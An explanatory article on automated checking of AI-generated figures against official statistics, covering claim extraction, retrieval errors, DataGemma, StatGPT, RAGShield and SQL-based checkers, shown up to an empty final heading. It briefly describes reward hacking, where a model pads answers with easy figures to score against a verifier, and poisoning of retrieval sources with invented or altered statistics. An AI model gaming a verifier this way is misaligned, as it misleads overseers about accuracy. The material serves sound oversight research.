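# Automated checking of AI-generated numbers against authoritative data

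## Why check numbers by machine, and what a checker does

Automated checking of AI-generated numbers means using software to compare figures in a language model's output with those in a trusted database. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce many numbers, including growth rates, populations, prices, tax thresholds and company revenues. A statistical office, a regulator or the company itself publishes official values for many of these. A program can look up the official value and flag the model's figure if the two disagree. A developer can show the flag to a reader or use it to score the model's answers during training.

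Checking AI-generated numbers by machine is a form of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI output that is too abundant or too difficult for them to check unaided. Most AI output has no official answer to check against. No table records whether a legal strategy is wise or a summary is fair, so researchers use indirect methods, such as having one model criticise another's work. Numbers look like an easier place to start, because many of them have an official value and because people are bad at checking them in bulk. Checking each figure by hand means finding the right table, row and year, and confirming the units. If a briefing contains 40 figures, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. An editor who spot-checks five of them will find no errors about 90% of the time.

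The difficulty is mostly the number of figures, though. A clerk with enough time could check nearly all of them, so success in checking numbers would not show how to supervise work that no human understands.

### The parts of a claim

A quantitative claim is a statement whose truth depends on a number. It has five parts: a value, a unit, a measured quantity, an entity and a period. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for marking verified figures in chatbot answers, gives the example of a user who asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024 and a chatbot that answers 5.69%. The value is 5.69 and the unit is percent. The measured quantity is the annual inflation-adjusted growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. The entity is the Philippines and the period is the calendar year 2024.

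If the value in a claim stays the same but any other part changes, the claim will probably be false. For example, the growth rate of total output in 2024 would be wrong for output per head, which grew more slowly because the population grew too. The fourth quarter of 2024 and the year 2023 also have their own growth rates. All of these figures are published, so a program can't check a number just by searching for it in a database.

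Settling the claim also takes an authoritative source, a database or publication that the people running the check agree to treat as correct. In the Philippine example it is the World Development Indicators, the World Bank's collection of national statistics. Such a source can still be wrong, and official figures change. In *Is ChatGPT Accurate?* (2026), a test by Ezz, the head of a marketing agency, two OpenAI models without web access gave Saturn 274 moons, which was NASA's count in March 2025, although the count had risen to 293 by August 2026. Economic series also go out of date, and an old version can keep circulating after its publisher has replaced it (OECD, *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics*, 2026).

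### How often models get figures wrong

In March 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots reproduce IMF statistics. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates from 2018 to 2025 in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, and named the latest issue of the IMF's World Economic Outlook as the source. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the answers were correct 34% of the time when the prompt was entered ten times in a single conversation, 17% when it was entered once in each of ten separate conversations, and 14% when it was entered five times in a conversation with the publication loaded.

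Neither the IMF's abstract nor the blog gives the version of ChatGPT or the rule for calling an answer correct, but the percentages help narrow down the rule. Each table holds 56 figures, covering seven countries over eight years. If each whole table had counted as one answer, ten prompts could only have produced multiples of 10%, and five prompts multiples of 20%. So 34, 17 and 14 almost certainly come from counting something smaller, most likely single figures. If so, ChatGPT got about five figures in six wrong in a fresh conversation, far more than one wrong cell per table. Some of these may be figures from older editions that the IMF has since revised. The 17% is also the fairest guide to what an ordinary user would have got by asking once, because ten repeats inside one conversation are not independent. The earlier tables stay in the model's input, and it can copy them.

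These results describe ChatGPT at some point before March 2026, and late-2026 systems do far better on simple lookups. On 30 November 2026, Ezz put 80 questions with checkable answers to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Sol got all 80 right with web search. Without it, the model got 68 right and missed every question about events of 2026. The free ChatGPT app got 76 right. Each setup ran only once, and a short question with one published answer is a much easier test than a table of 56 growth rates. The remaining errors can also be ones that hardly any reader would catch by eye. For example, the app gave 12,795,492 as the product of 4,387 and 2,916, when the right answer is 12,792,492.

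*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) is the closest late-2026 counterpart to the IMF's test, and its results are less reassuring. Necula asked Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to write programs that fetch figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Each of the 30 requests, such as one for the gap between female and male unemployment, named the dataset to use. Necula ran every request three times under each condition. An answer counted as exact only if the program ran and the dataset, filters (country, age group, year), shape of the result, values and unit were all correct.

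When the model received only the request, 27.8% of its 90 answers were exact. Adding a card that listed the dataset's codes raised that to 51.1%, and allowing up to three attempts as well raised it to 76.7%. Necula had switched off the model's extended reasoning, so late-2026 models could probably score higher. A more lasting finding is that the model typically asked Eurostat for the wrong slice of the data. With only the request, 39 of the 90 runs failed on the filters, while only one failed on the values after getting everything else right. Even with the card and up to three attempts, more than 20% of the programs that ran produced a wrong answer and no error message.

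Scores are lower still on longer tasks, partly because a single miss can fail the whole attempt. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave models 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets and passed an attempt only if it met every criterion on an expert's list. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. The lists average about 11 criteria, so a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would score about the same.

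Saturn, a British AI firm that serves financial advisers, applied a similar all-or-nothing rule to 121 questions about money. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 current models in the test averaged 43% and the best reached 61%. More than half of the failed answers left something out. A number checker would miss those omissions because it can only test figures that the answer contains.

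Numbers have to be checked in each answer as it comes out, even if the model has been thoroughly tested, because models don't give the same answer every time and the facts change. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, repeats easy questions and gives credit only when the model is right on every pass. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, managed that on just over 92% of the question families, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. When one right answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored above 99%. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports the results of putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current.

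### From a claim to a verdict

A verifier is an automated procedure that takes a claim and returns a verdict. It first extracts the claim from the text and fills in the five parts, including any that the sentence leaves out, such as a year given only at the start of the answer. Next it finds the series in the authoritative source that matches the measured quantity and retrieves the figure for that entity and period. If the source doesn't list the figure, the verifier may have to compute it, for instance when the claim gives a growth rate and the table has only yearly totals. The retrieved or computed figure is the reference value. The verifier then compares the claimed figure with the reference value under a comparison policy, which sets how close the two must be and how to treat rounding, units and words such as "about".

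Three verdicts are possible. A claim is supported if the figures agree under the policy and contradicted if they don't. The verdict is "not enough information" if the source cannot settle the claim, for example because it lacks the series, the period is too recent, or the claim is too vague to match to anything. In the Philippine example, the verifier found the right series but raised a warning because the World Bank's figure has more decimals than 5.69 and the comparison policy required an exact match. A policy that allowed for rounding would have passed the claim.

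Finding the right number to compare with is harder than making the comparison, and tests run in 2025 by a US government team give decent evidence of this. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for federal spending figures and got no correct answers. On local health statistics, the two models were right 2.1% of the time. When the team gave models a simulated database response, the models picked out the correct value nearly every time, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 95% with a direct connection to the databases. A short, structured response seems to help much more than a long document, judging by the IMF's result of 14% with the whole publication loaded.

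So a verifier with access to the database has an advantage over a chatbot without it. But if the verifier uses a language model to write the query, it can make the same errors that Necula counted. The risk is greatest when one model writes both the claim and the query, because it may pick the same wrong series both times. The figures will then agree, and the verifier will mark the claim as supported. Taking the number from an official database, as the IMF's StatGPT tool does, guards against invented figures but not against a query for the wrong series.

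### How a verifier can be wrong

Suppose a verifier works through 1,000 claims, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The counts below are made up.

| | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 765 | 45 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong claims | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that the verifier passes as supported, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false rejection rate is the share of right claims that it fails to pass. It contradicted 45 right claims and could not settle another 90, so the rate is 135 out of 900, or 15%. Coverage is the share of all claims that the verifier marks as either supported or contradicted, here 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. It is easy to improve any one of these measures at the expense of the others. A verifier that returned "not enough information" for every claim would have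 a false acceptance rate of zero, but it would also have zero coverage and a false rejection rate of 100%.

The share of contradictions that are false alarms also depends on how many of the claims are wrong. The verifier in the table contradicts only 5% of the right claims, but 45 of its 115 contradictions, about four in ten, are false alarms. If the model improves until only 10 claims in 1,000 are wrong, the same verifier will contradict about 50 right claims and 7 wrong ones. A checker of fixed quality therefore becomes more annoying to use as models improve, and a person who has looked into a run of false alarms may well stop looking into the contradictions it reports.

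A checker's false rejections can also look like the model's mistakes. Necula ran the Eurostat test twice because the instructions in the first run didn't specify how to write units or label the entries in a ranking. Claude wrote Eurostat's own code for millions of euros where the scoring program required "million euro", so answers with exactly the right figures failed. In one of the two conditions that allowed three attempts, this made the score 23.4 points too low.

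### Verdicts as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a person or program gives it a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier can supply the reward, for example by adding one point for each supported claim and subtracting one for each contradicted claim. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at what the designers wanted to measure. A model could do this by padding its answers with easy figures, such as the populations of large countries, to gain a point for each. It could also gain points from wrong claims that the verifier accepts. The ten such claims in the table are chance errors to a reader, but in training each would receive a point, making similar claims more likely.

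## Identifying what a number refers to and retrieving the official value

Before looking anything up, a verifier has to identify which numbers in an answer are claims and what each one describes. For example, the made-up sentence "Revenue rose 12% to $4.6 billion in 2025, the best result in eleven years" contains four numbers but only three quantitative claims, because 2025 is the period. A program also needs the revenue for 2024 to check the 12%, and every annual figure back to 2015 to check "eleven years". A search for digits would miss this last claim because "eleven" is spelled out.

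### Two ways of marking the numbers

The model that writes the answer can annotate its own figures, or a separate program can extract them from the finished text. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google (2024) trained the company's small Gemma models to write a plain-English question next to each statistic, which a second program then used to query a database. Proof-Carrying Numbers, the proposal behind the Philippine example, also relies on the generating model to link its figures to data entries. An advantage of annotation is that the model has the user's question and its own earlier paragraphs in its input, so it can use a year mentioned three paragraphs back.

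With annotation, numbers the model doesn't tag are never looked up in the database, so a score that counts only tagged numbers makes the answer look more accurate than it is. A tag can also describe a different statistic from the one in the sentence. In Google's tests, about 7% of the statistics retrieved were for questions that didn't match the claim.

A checker can extract figures from finished text without the writer's cooperation. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a checker for the documents that US government chatbots draw on. It uses fixed text patterns to find dollar amounts, percentages, monthly rates and dates, then a second set of patterns to link each figure to what it measures, such as the standard tax deduction for single filers. The extractor found 2,205 numerical claims in 2,742 passages from five publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

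Extracting a number from a document can separate it from the text that explains what it refers to. A tax worksheet, for example, may include the line "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly" without repeating what the $12,000 is for. Patil's program linked 87.1% of the figures to a subject when it used 100 patterns and looked at each sentence mostly in isolation. The share rose to 98.5% when the program could take the subject from neighbouring sentences, and to 99.8% when 20 more patterns were added.

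These percentages count every figure that received a subject, whether or not it was the right one. A sentence that inherits its subject from the one before will always get a label, even if the text has moved on to something else. A better but much smaller test of accuracy used 12 passages with 25 known claims. The extractor found all 25 and added five that it shouldn't have. One of the five was $31,000, the total that people can pay into a type of pension plan, which the text gave alongside the basic limit of $23,500 and an extra $7,500. If a verifier compares that total with the basic limit, it will flag a correct number.

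Patil also tried writing figures in ways meant to evade the patterns, which missed "Fifteen thousand five hundred dollars", "$15.5K" and "103.3% of the prior year amount". Chatbots use such phrasing in ordinary output, and the patterns would also miss "roughly doubled". A language model can extract the figures instead and will handle most such phrasing, but it can misread a sentence, so the extraction is fallible just as the chatbot's writing is.

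Neither method handles implied comparisons well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether California is the biggest economy in the world. California is a US state, but the question compares it with countries. Similarly, "third-highest unemployment" is neither true nor false until someone decides whether the ranking covers the euro area, the European Union or every country with data. None of the five parts of a claim specifies the comparison group, so checking rankings would need a sixth part that does.

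The two methods work better together. Digits and number words are easy to find, so a program can list all of them in the finished text and compare the list with the model's tags. The tags identify what each number refers to, and the program shows the reader any untagged number as unchecked. This adds very little computation.

### Which official value?

After identifying that a claim is about inflation in France in 2024, a verifier still has to pick a data series. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a slide deck by a senior IMF statistician, illustrates the problem with a request for "some economic growth and inflation indicators" for the G7. Tebrake lists 20 places to look, from the OECD to Bloomberg, and 11 indicators that might fit, including two versions of the US consumer price index for city dwellers. Nearly all of these indicators are reasonable choices,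 but they measure slightly different things.

Government debt is a good example because its definitions give very different values. Gross debt is what a government owes, and net debt subtracts the financial assets it holds. In one of Tebrake's examples, an AI tool gave a debt figure of 117.1, while the IMF's October 2024 tables listed 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The tool's figure is just under 5% too low for gross debt and 20% too high for net debt. It is wrong on either definition, but a verifier with a 5% tolerance would narrowly accept it as gross debt.

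The verifier should choose the data series from the words of the claim, before it looks at the claimed value. If it instead tries several definitions and accepts the claim when any of them fits, a wrong figure is more likely to pass. For example, if each of four candidate series independently has a 5% chance of lying close to a wrong figure by coincidence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

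A checker can choose the right series from a sentence's wording only if the database describes its series well. These descriptions, called metadata, cover what a series measures, in what unit, for whom and how often. Verhulst and Zable warn in Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* that where metadata are thin, a system may equate "inflation" with whichever indicator is easiest to reach. The person building a checker can reduce this risk by writing down defaults where users can see them, though some users will disagree with the choices. For example, "inflation" could mean the annual average change in the all-items consumer price index unless the sentence specifies something else.

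A checker also has to choose which vintage of a series to use, meaning the series as it stood on a particular date, rather than accept whichever one the database returns. Suppose a statistical office publishes a growth estimate of 1.8% in February and revises it to 2.1% in May. A chatbot that answered 1.8% in March was right that day. If the answer is checked in June, the verdict is "contradicted" against the latest vintage and "supported" against the March vintage. Someone about to use the number in June needs the first verdict, while a developer who wants to know whether the model reported its source faithfully needs the second. Many databases serve only current values, so a developer who wants to reproduce a verdict later has to save a dated copy of the figure.

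Patil's checker keeps a calendar of when US agencies normally change their figures. For instance, the tax authority announces new thresholds in October or November, and they take effect on 1 January. The checker raises a warning when a figure changes outside the usual window. Patil tested the calendar on only eight cases, all of which it got right, so there is little evidence of how it would handle an emergency tax change in June. A verifier could also use the calendar to decide when to fetch a fresh copy of the official data.

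Language models are a poor guide to whether a figure is still current. In a 2025 study cited by the OECD, researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The study didn't test statistics, and newer models with web access may well do better. Still, a verifier should take the revision status from the publisher rather than from a model's memory.

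### DataGemma

DataGemma, released by Google in 2024, is the most thoroughly documented attempt to combine these pieces. Its reference source was Data Commons, a Google repository of public statistics from the United Nations, census offices, health agencies and others. At the time, Data Commons held more than 250 billion data points and covered the United States far better than any other country. The models are long out of date, but the breakdown of errors is still informative.

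In the first variant, which Google calls retrieval interleaved generation, the model answers as usual but inserts a question beside each statistic. Google trained the model to do this on about 400 examples. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the questions in those examples, and people corrected them by hand. A second program identifies the variable in each question (such as the unemployment rate) by searching for the closest match in meaning, the place by matching names, and any operation, such as a ranking or a rate of change, with fixed patterns. It then fits these parts into one of a small set of templates, of the form "How many XX in YY", and sends the result to Data Commons. The returned figure and its source appear next to the model's figure, and the reader judges between the two figures.

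Google tested this on 101 questions written for the purpose, five of which were unrelated to statistics. The retrieved figure was right in 57.7% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.8% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The models' own figures were right in 4.9% and 16.7% of cases, respectively. Google also published how often both figures were right, so you can subtract to find how often only one was.

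| | 7B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics compared | 366 | 114 |
| Both figures right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Only the retrieved figure right | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Only the model's figure right | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The columns add up to about 93%, and the paper doesn't account for the rest. When exactly one of the two figures was right, it was the retrieved one 95% of the time for the smaller model (55.5 out of 58.2) and 88% of the time for the larger model (49.1 out of 56.1). Retrieval was about equally good for both models. The percentage is lower for the larger model because that model was right more often, so a disagreement is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

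If the pairs in the "both wrong" row also disagreed with each other, as wrong figures usually do, then the smaller model was wrong in 97% of all disagreements and the larger model in 92%. The retrieved figure was right in only about 60% of them. A disagreement with DataGemma was therefore good evidence that a weak model was wrong, but the retrieved figure was not a reliable correction.

With a strong model, most disagreements between the model's figure and the retrieved value would be false alarms. Suppose a model gets 90% of its figures right, the retrieval stays at 58%, and the two err independently. (Independence fits Google's data rather well. For the larger model, it would put both figures right in 16.7% times 58.8%, or 9.8%, of cases, and the actual share was 9.7%.) The model would then be right and the retrieval wrong in 37.8% of cases, while the model would be wrong in 10%, so nearly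 four out of five disagreements would be false alarms. Checking a late-2026 model therefore requires a retrieval step that is more accurate than the model.

Most of the retrieval errors occurred because Data Commons returned a figure that was somewhat related to the question but didn't answer it. This happened for 26.5% of the smaller model's statistics and 21.1% of the larger one's, often because Data Commons had no data for the closest match. Returning a related figure in these cases looks like a design mistake, at least for a checker. It is worse than returning nothing, because the reader sees an official-looking number that appears to contradict a claim about something else.

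Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that Data Commons returned data for only 23 to 24% of questions. Their own counts are higher, at 366 of 793 questions (46%) for the smaller model and 114 of 407 (28%) for the larger, and it isn't clear why. By either measure, more than half the questions went unanswered, most often because Data Commons didn't have the dataset.

People preferred the annotated answers to the original models' answers 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that readers simply like answers with statistics, which the training had made the models produce more often. Reader preference is therefore not a very useful measure of whether the checking works.

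The second variant, retrieval augmented generation, fetches the data before the model answers. A small trained model turns the user's question into several simple ones, such as "What is the life expectancy in each country?" Data Commons returns whole tables, which Gemini 1.5 Pro receives with the original question. The input averaged 38,000 tokens (word fragments) and reached 348,000 for the widest comparisons. The question-writing model did worse when Google gave it the full list of Data Commons variables to choose from, because a topic like "healthiest countries" matched too many of them.

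About 99% of the figures in the resulting answers were accurate, compared with 39% of the 28 figures that Gemini produced without the tables. However, Google's graders checked the figures against the retrieved tables, so the 99% measures how faithfully the model copied. A figure copied correctly from the wrong table would count as accurate.

The conclusions the model drew from the figures were less reliable. When the smaller of two models wrote the questions, 72% of the conclusions were correct, 6% incorrect and 22% unsupported. When the larger one wrote them, 76% were correct, 20% incorrect and 4% unsupported. Some errors were plain mistakes, such as leaving a country out of a top five. Others went beyond the data, such as inferring from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. The same Gemini model wrote the answers in both cases, so the large differences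 suggest that graders found it hard to separate incorrect conclusions from unsupported ones. The combined error rate of roughly a quarter is probably more trustworthy. A verifier that checks only the numbers will miss all of these errors. The answers also used Data Commons figures for only 24 to 29% of the questions.

### After DataGemma

Google has since dropped the idea that a model needs special training to retrieve data. In September 2025 it released a server that lets AI agents query Data Commons directly, so a general-purpose model can search for a variable, check the results and try again. Tests on federal data by Mendoza and colleagues suggest that this works much better.

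The IMF's StatGPT takes the numbers in its answers from statistical agencies, not from the language model. The model turns the user's request into a structured query, and a program sends the query to an agency's interface, which returns the number. Tebrake's slides describe several agents. One writes queries, one tells users which datasets exist, and others handle knowledge and general questions. According to BigDATAwire's *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility*, more than 100 representatives of statistical organisations helped evaluate version 2.0, which covered eight public datasets.

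Tebrake and colleagues write that this design returns the exact published figure "every time", which is true only if the query specifies the right series. They seem aware of this, since they spend much of their 2026 paper asking statistical offices for open interfaces and richer metadata, without which a program can't tell one series from another.

In 2026, the OECD is worried that a retrieved figure can lose its reference period, its revision footnote or the name of the institution as it passes through several programs on its way to the reader. It wants statistical offices to follow their figures through that whole process and monitor how chatbots restate them. A verifier can help by storing more than the value. Its record should include at least the publisher, series code, period, unit, vintage and any footnote, so that a person who doubts a verdict can see what the program compared.

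### Finding one table among hundreds

DataGemma's tests were small and their questions were fairly general. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test of retrieval, with 78,503 claims based on 434 OECD tables that average almost 600,000 rows each. About 47,000 of the claims are in English, and the rest are in Chinese, Hindi and Spanish.

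A program first searched the tables for data points worth making a claim about, and a language model then put each into a sentence. The program used six types of claim, based on those fact-checkers often deal with.

| Claim type | What the claim asserts about a country | What the program required |
|---|---|---|
| Have-Trait | It had a certain value in a certain year | The value starts or ends a notable change |
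| Change-Over-Time | Its value went from A to B | The same data points as for a change in rank |
| Change-in-Rank | It moved from one rank to another | A large move, or a rank that at least doubled or halved |
| Top-K | It was among the top or bottom 3 or 5 | At least 20 countries with data |
| Constant-Change | Its value rose or fell every year | At least eight years in a row |
| Historical-Extreme | Its value was the highest or lowest in N years | N of at least 10 |

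Only the first type can be settled by looking up a single cell. A Historical-Extreme claim needs at least ten years of data, and a Top-K claim needs every country in the table. The rankings also imply a comparison group, which is whichever countries reported that measure in that year.

Devasier and colleagues also built a checker. It splits a claim into simple parts and, for each part, picks the table whose name, description and columns are closest in meaning. A language model then writes a database query (the subject of the next section), reads the result and gives a verdict. The checker picked the right table for 32.2% of the parts and retrieved the right data for 18.3%, so it found the right data only about 57% of the time when it had the right table. On the claims that people had reviewed, it reached the right verdict 15.5% of the time, which rose to 36.0% when the researchers gave it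 the correct table.

The checker had the right data for 52% of the parts it called true, but for only 21% of those it called false. A number from the wrong row will almost never match the claim, so a checker that looks in the wrong place tends to find a contradiction. Its verdict is then wrong if the claim is true but counts as correct if the claim is false, even though the evidence is equally bad. A test set with many false claims can therefore make a poor retriever look better than it is.

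There is reason to expect better results from a current system, because the checker ran on a small open model, Qwen3-30B, and used only the closest table. A late-2026 agent could open several tables and compare them. But the test was lenient in one respect, because its errors were large. The researchers made false claims out of true ones by multiplying values by factors such as 0.5 or 2, shifting ranks by a lot or reversing the direction of a trend. Real errors are often smaller, like the 117.1 for a debt of 123.3. Some claims were also faulty to begin with. Native speakers rated around 90% of the English, Chinese and Spanish claims as good, but only 66% of the Hindi ones.

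A model can't make up for weak retrieval by remembering the figures. When the value in a claim was hidden, Qwen3 filled in the exact number for 2% of the simple claims it was asked about and came within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for about 15%. Larger models remember more, but they can't be expected to know figures as specific as the number of injury crashes on Swedish roads in a particular year.

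### Invented and altered sources

All of this assumes that the source is trustworthy, which a verifier that searches the open web cannot take for granted. An experiment in 2026 showed how easily someone can supply such a verifier with bad data. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*, Yesilyurt (2026) describes setting up a website with 50,000 invented statistics, all generated in a single day, to see which AI systems would pick them up. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a company whose customers want to appear in chatbot answers.

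Seven months later, the figures had appeared in an academic article, an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group and an Indian business publication. More than 330 other websites, including Shopify and DHL, linked to the site. In the most recent 30 days, ChatGPT had opened its pages about 72,000 times while answering users. KIberblick's *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (2026) adds that the project cost about $50, or roughly a tenth of a cent per page. Google listed nearly all the pages within a week, but ChatGPT kept using the site even after two Google updates soon afterwards made it almost invisible in search results.

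As KIberblick also points out, the evidence is limited because the measurements come from Yesilyurt's own tools, the employer has an interest in the result, and the experiment covered only ChatGPT. ChatGPT does not necessarily quote every page it opens, so the 72,000 is an upper limit on how often the pages contributed to an answer during those 30 days. Yesilyurt calls every number deliberately false, but according to KIberblick they were unchecked output from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, so a few may have been right by chance.

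Planted material doesn't always spread, either. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reports on researchers who posted about a concept they had invented on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' other topics mostly did not spread. A plausible explanation is that only the planted pages discussed the made-up concept, so they had no competition. Obscure statistics are in much the same position because few pages discuss them.

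If a chatbot takes a figure from the invented site, a verifier searching for the claim can find the same site and mark the figure as supported. Restricting the verifier to a fixed list of official publishers prevents this, and KIberblick recommends such a list to developers.

A fixed list doesn't help if someone alters a document already on it. Patil's RAGShield addresses this threat. Many systems search documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings capture a passage's topic but barely reflect the figures in it. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the similarity between the old and new passages was 0.9998 out of 1. A filter that looks for passages with an unusual meaning will therefore miss the change.

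RAGShield instead keeps a registry of every figure it has extracted, filed by what the figure measures, the category it applies to and the unit. For example, if a new document gives the standard deduction for single filers as $15,500, but three other sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, the program blocks the passage as suspicious. A figure counts as verified if there are at least two other sources for it and more than 80% of them agree with it.

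In Patil's main test, the registry caught all 430 alterations to real IRS text, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82%. But the test favored the registry, because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places. These made up 86 of the 199 entries, and the other 57% had nothing to be cross-checked against. The test for false alarms used 100 general passages with no government figures, so the check never ran and the resulting rate of zero is of little use to a prospective user. When RAGShield can't match a figure's description, it looks for entries with a similar value instead. Choosing a reference by its closeness to the claim gives wrong figures extra chances to pass.

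The registry also depends on most of its sources being accurate. When Patil corrupted a third of them, it still caught 83% of the alterations, but once more than half are corrupt, the majority value is wrong and the program may flag the correct figure. A registry built from the open web could fail without anyone tampering with it. If several websites copy an invented figure from a site like Yesilyurt's, a program that counts them as separate sources will treat their agreement as confirmation.

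A verifier limited to official publishers would have avoided the mistake only by leaving most of the site's figures unchecked. Yesilyurt's pages covered subjects such as search engine marketing and social media in 200 countries, and few statistical offices publish data on these subjects.

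## Translating a claim into a database query

Even after finding the right table, a verifier often has to calculate the reference value. Jayasekara and Trummer, in *Demonstrating CEDAR*, give the example of a claim that 29% of people aged 60 and over got their weather forecast from local news. The survey behind it has one row per respondent, with columns for age, region and usual source of forecasts, so no cell contains the 29%. A program has to count the respondents aged 60 and over, count how many of them chose local news, and divide the second count by the first. Averages, totals and rankings also combine many cells.

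Programs usually give a database such instructions in SQL (Structured Query Language). A query for the weather claim could look like this:

```
SELECT 100.0 * COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE source = 'Local TV News') / COUNT(*)
FROM survey
WHERE age = '60+'
```

FROM names the table, the last line keeps only the rows for people aged 60 and over, and SELECT defines the calculation. A small mistake can change the answer without causing an error message. Suppose 250 of the survey's 1,000 respondents are 60 or over, and 72 of those 250 rely on local news. The correct answer is 28.8%. A query that divides by all 1,000 respondents returns 7.2%. If 200 respondents of all ages rely on local news, a query that divides by those 200 returns 36%, the share of local news users who are 60 or over.

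Averaging rates can cause a similar error. If unemployment is 10% in a region with 100,000 workers and 4% in a region with 900,000, SQL's AVG function gives 7%, but the rate for the two regions together is 4.6%.

### AggChecker

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a checker built before language models could write SQL reliably. It assembles each query from a function such as a count or an average, a column to apply it to, and conditions on the rows. The test data sets allowed about 38 billion such queries on average. AggChecker uses the words near the number to rank the possible parts of the query, and assumes that claims in the same article tend to use the same columns. It then runs the most likely queries, often tens of thousands, and favours those whose result rounds to the claimed figure.

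One test article, about suspensions in American football, said that one lifetime ban was for gambling. The table records a lifetime ban as "indef" in a column called "games", which keyword matching is unlikely to find. Before running any queries, AggChecker rated a count of all gambling suspensions 3.6 times as likely as the correct query, which counts only lifetime bans for gambling. The first query returned five and the correct one returned one, matching the article, so AggChecker then rated the correct query 3.3 times as likely as the other.

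Articles are harder to translate than the short questions people usually ask a database. About 30% of the claims didn't state the operation, such as a count or a sum, and 29% shared a sentence with another claim.

### How CEDAR translates a claim

Jayasekara and Trummer (2025), in *CEDAR*, describe a successor, also from Cornell University, in which language models write the queries. One of its test claims comes from an article about airline safety, which said that Malaysia Airlines' two fatal accidents that year were its first since 1995. When the researchers gave a model the whole sentence, it wrote a query like this (slightly simplified):

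```
SELECT 2 FROM airlines
WHERE airline = 'Malaysia Airlines' AND fatal_accidents_00_14 = 2
```

The query can only return 2 or nothing, so it can never show what the right number is. Without its final condition, it would return 2 whatever the table contained.

CEDAR therefore masks the claimed value. It replaces the number with "x" in the sentence, and puts the masked sentence back into its paragraph, before a model receives either. The model then wrote the query that the researchers wanted:

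```
SELECT fatal_accidents_00_14 FROM airlines
WHERE airline = 'Malaysia Airlines'
```

This returns the number in the table, which the program can compare with the claimed "two". But the query doesn't test "this year" or "since 1995". Judging by its name, the column covers 2000 to 2014, so an airline with one fatal accident in 2005 and another in 2014 would also get a 2. Masking covers only the claim's own sentence, so the number can still reach the model if it appears elsewhere in the paragraph.

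CEDAR's cheapest method calls a language model once, with instructions to think of a question to which "x" is the answer and write SQL that answers it. The prompt also includes the table's columns, a suggested format for percentages and the surrounding paragraph. After CEDAR accepts its first translation in a document, it adds that translation to later prompts as an example. This helps if the example is right, but an accepted mistake could spread to the rest of the document.

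A single call often fails when the model doesn't have the exact spellings used in the table. For these cases, CEDAR has an agent, a language model that works in steps and can use two tools. One lists the distinct values in a column, and the other runs a trial query and returns the result with a short comment on how it compares with the claimed value.

In the published example, the claim is that Americans drink 84 glasses of wine a year, with the 84 masked. The agent first looked for "United States" and got an error because no row matched. It then listed the values in the country column, found "USA" and ran a corrected query, which returned 84.

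Jayasekara and Trummer keep the comments coarse so that the agent can't copy the claimed number into a query. For numbers, the comment is "close", "greater" or "smaller". In the wine example, however, the tool returned a much more informative comment, "Value is correct". An agent that receives it has good reason to stop, even if the query reached the number by coincidence.

An agent may also spread a calculation over several queries. To find the racing driver with the most Formula One wins, it might first ask for the highest number of wins, get 105, and then ask which driver has 105. The last query alone doesn't show where the 105 came from, and it would stop working if the record holder won again. CEDAR combines the queries into one by replacing any number in a later query that matches an earlier result with the query that produced it. In this example, the combined query finds the driver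 whose wins equal the maximum. Because CEDAR matches numbers by value, it can occasionally link two that are equal by chance.

### The plausibility test

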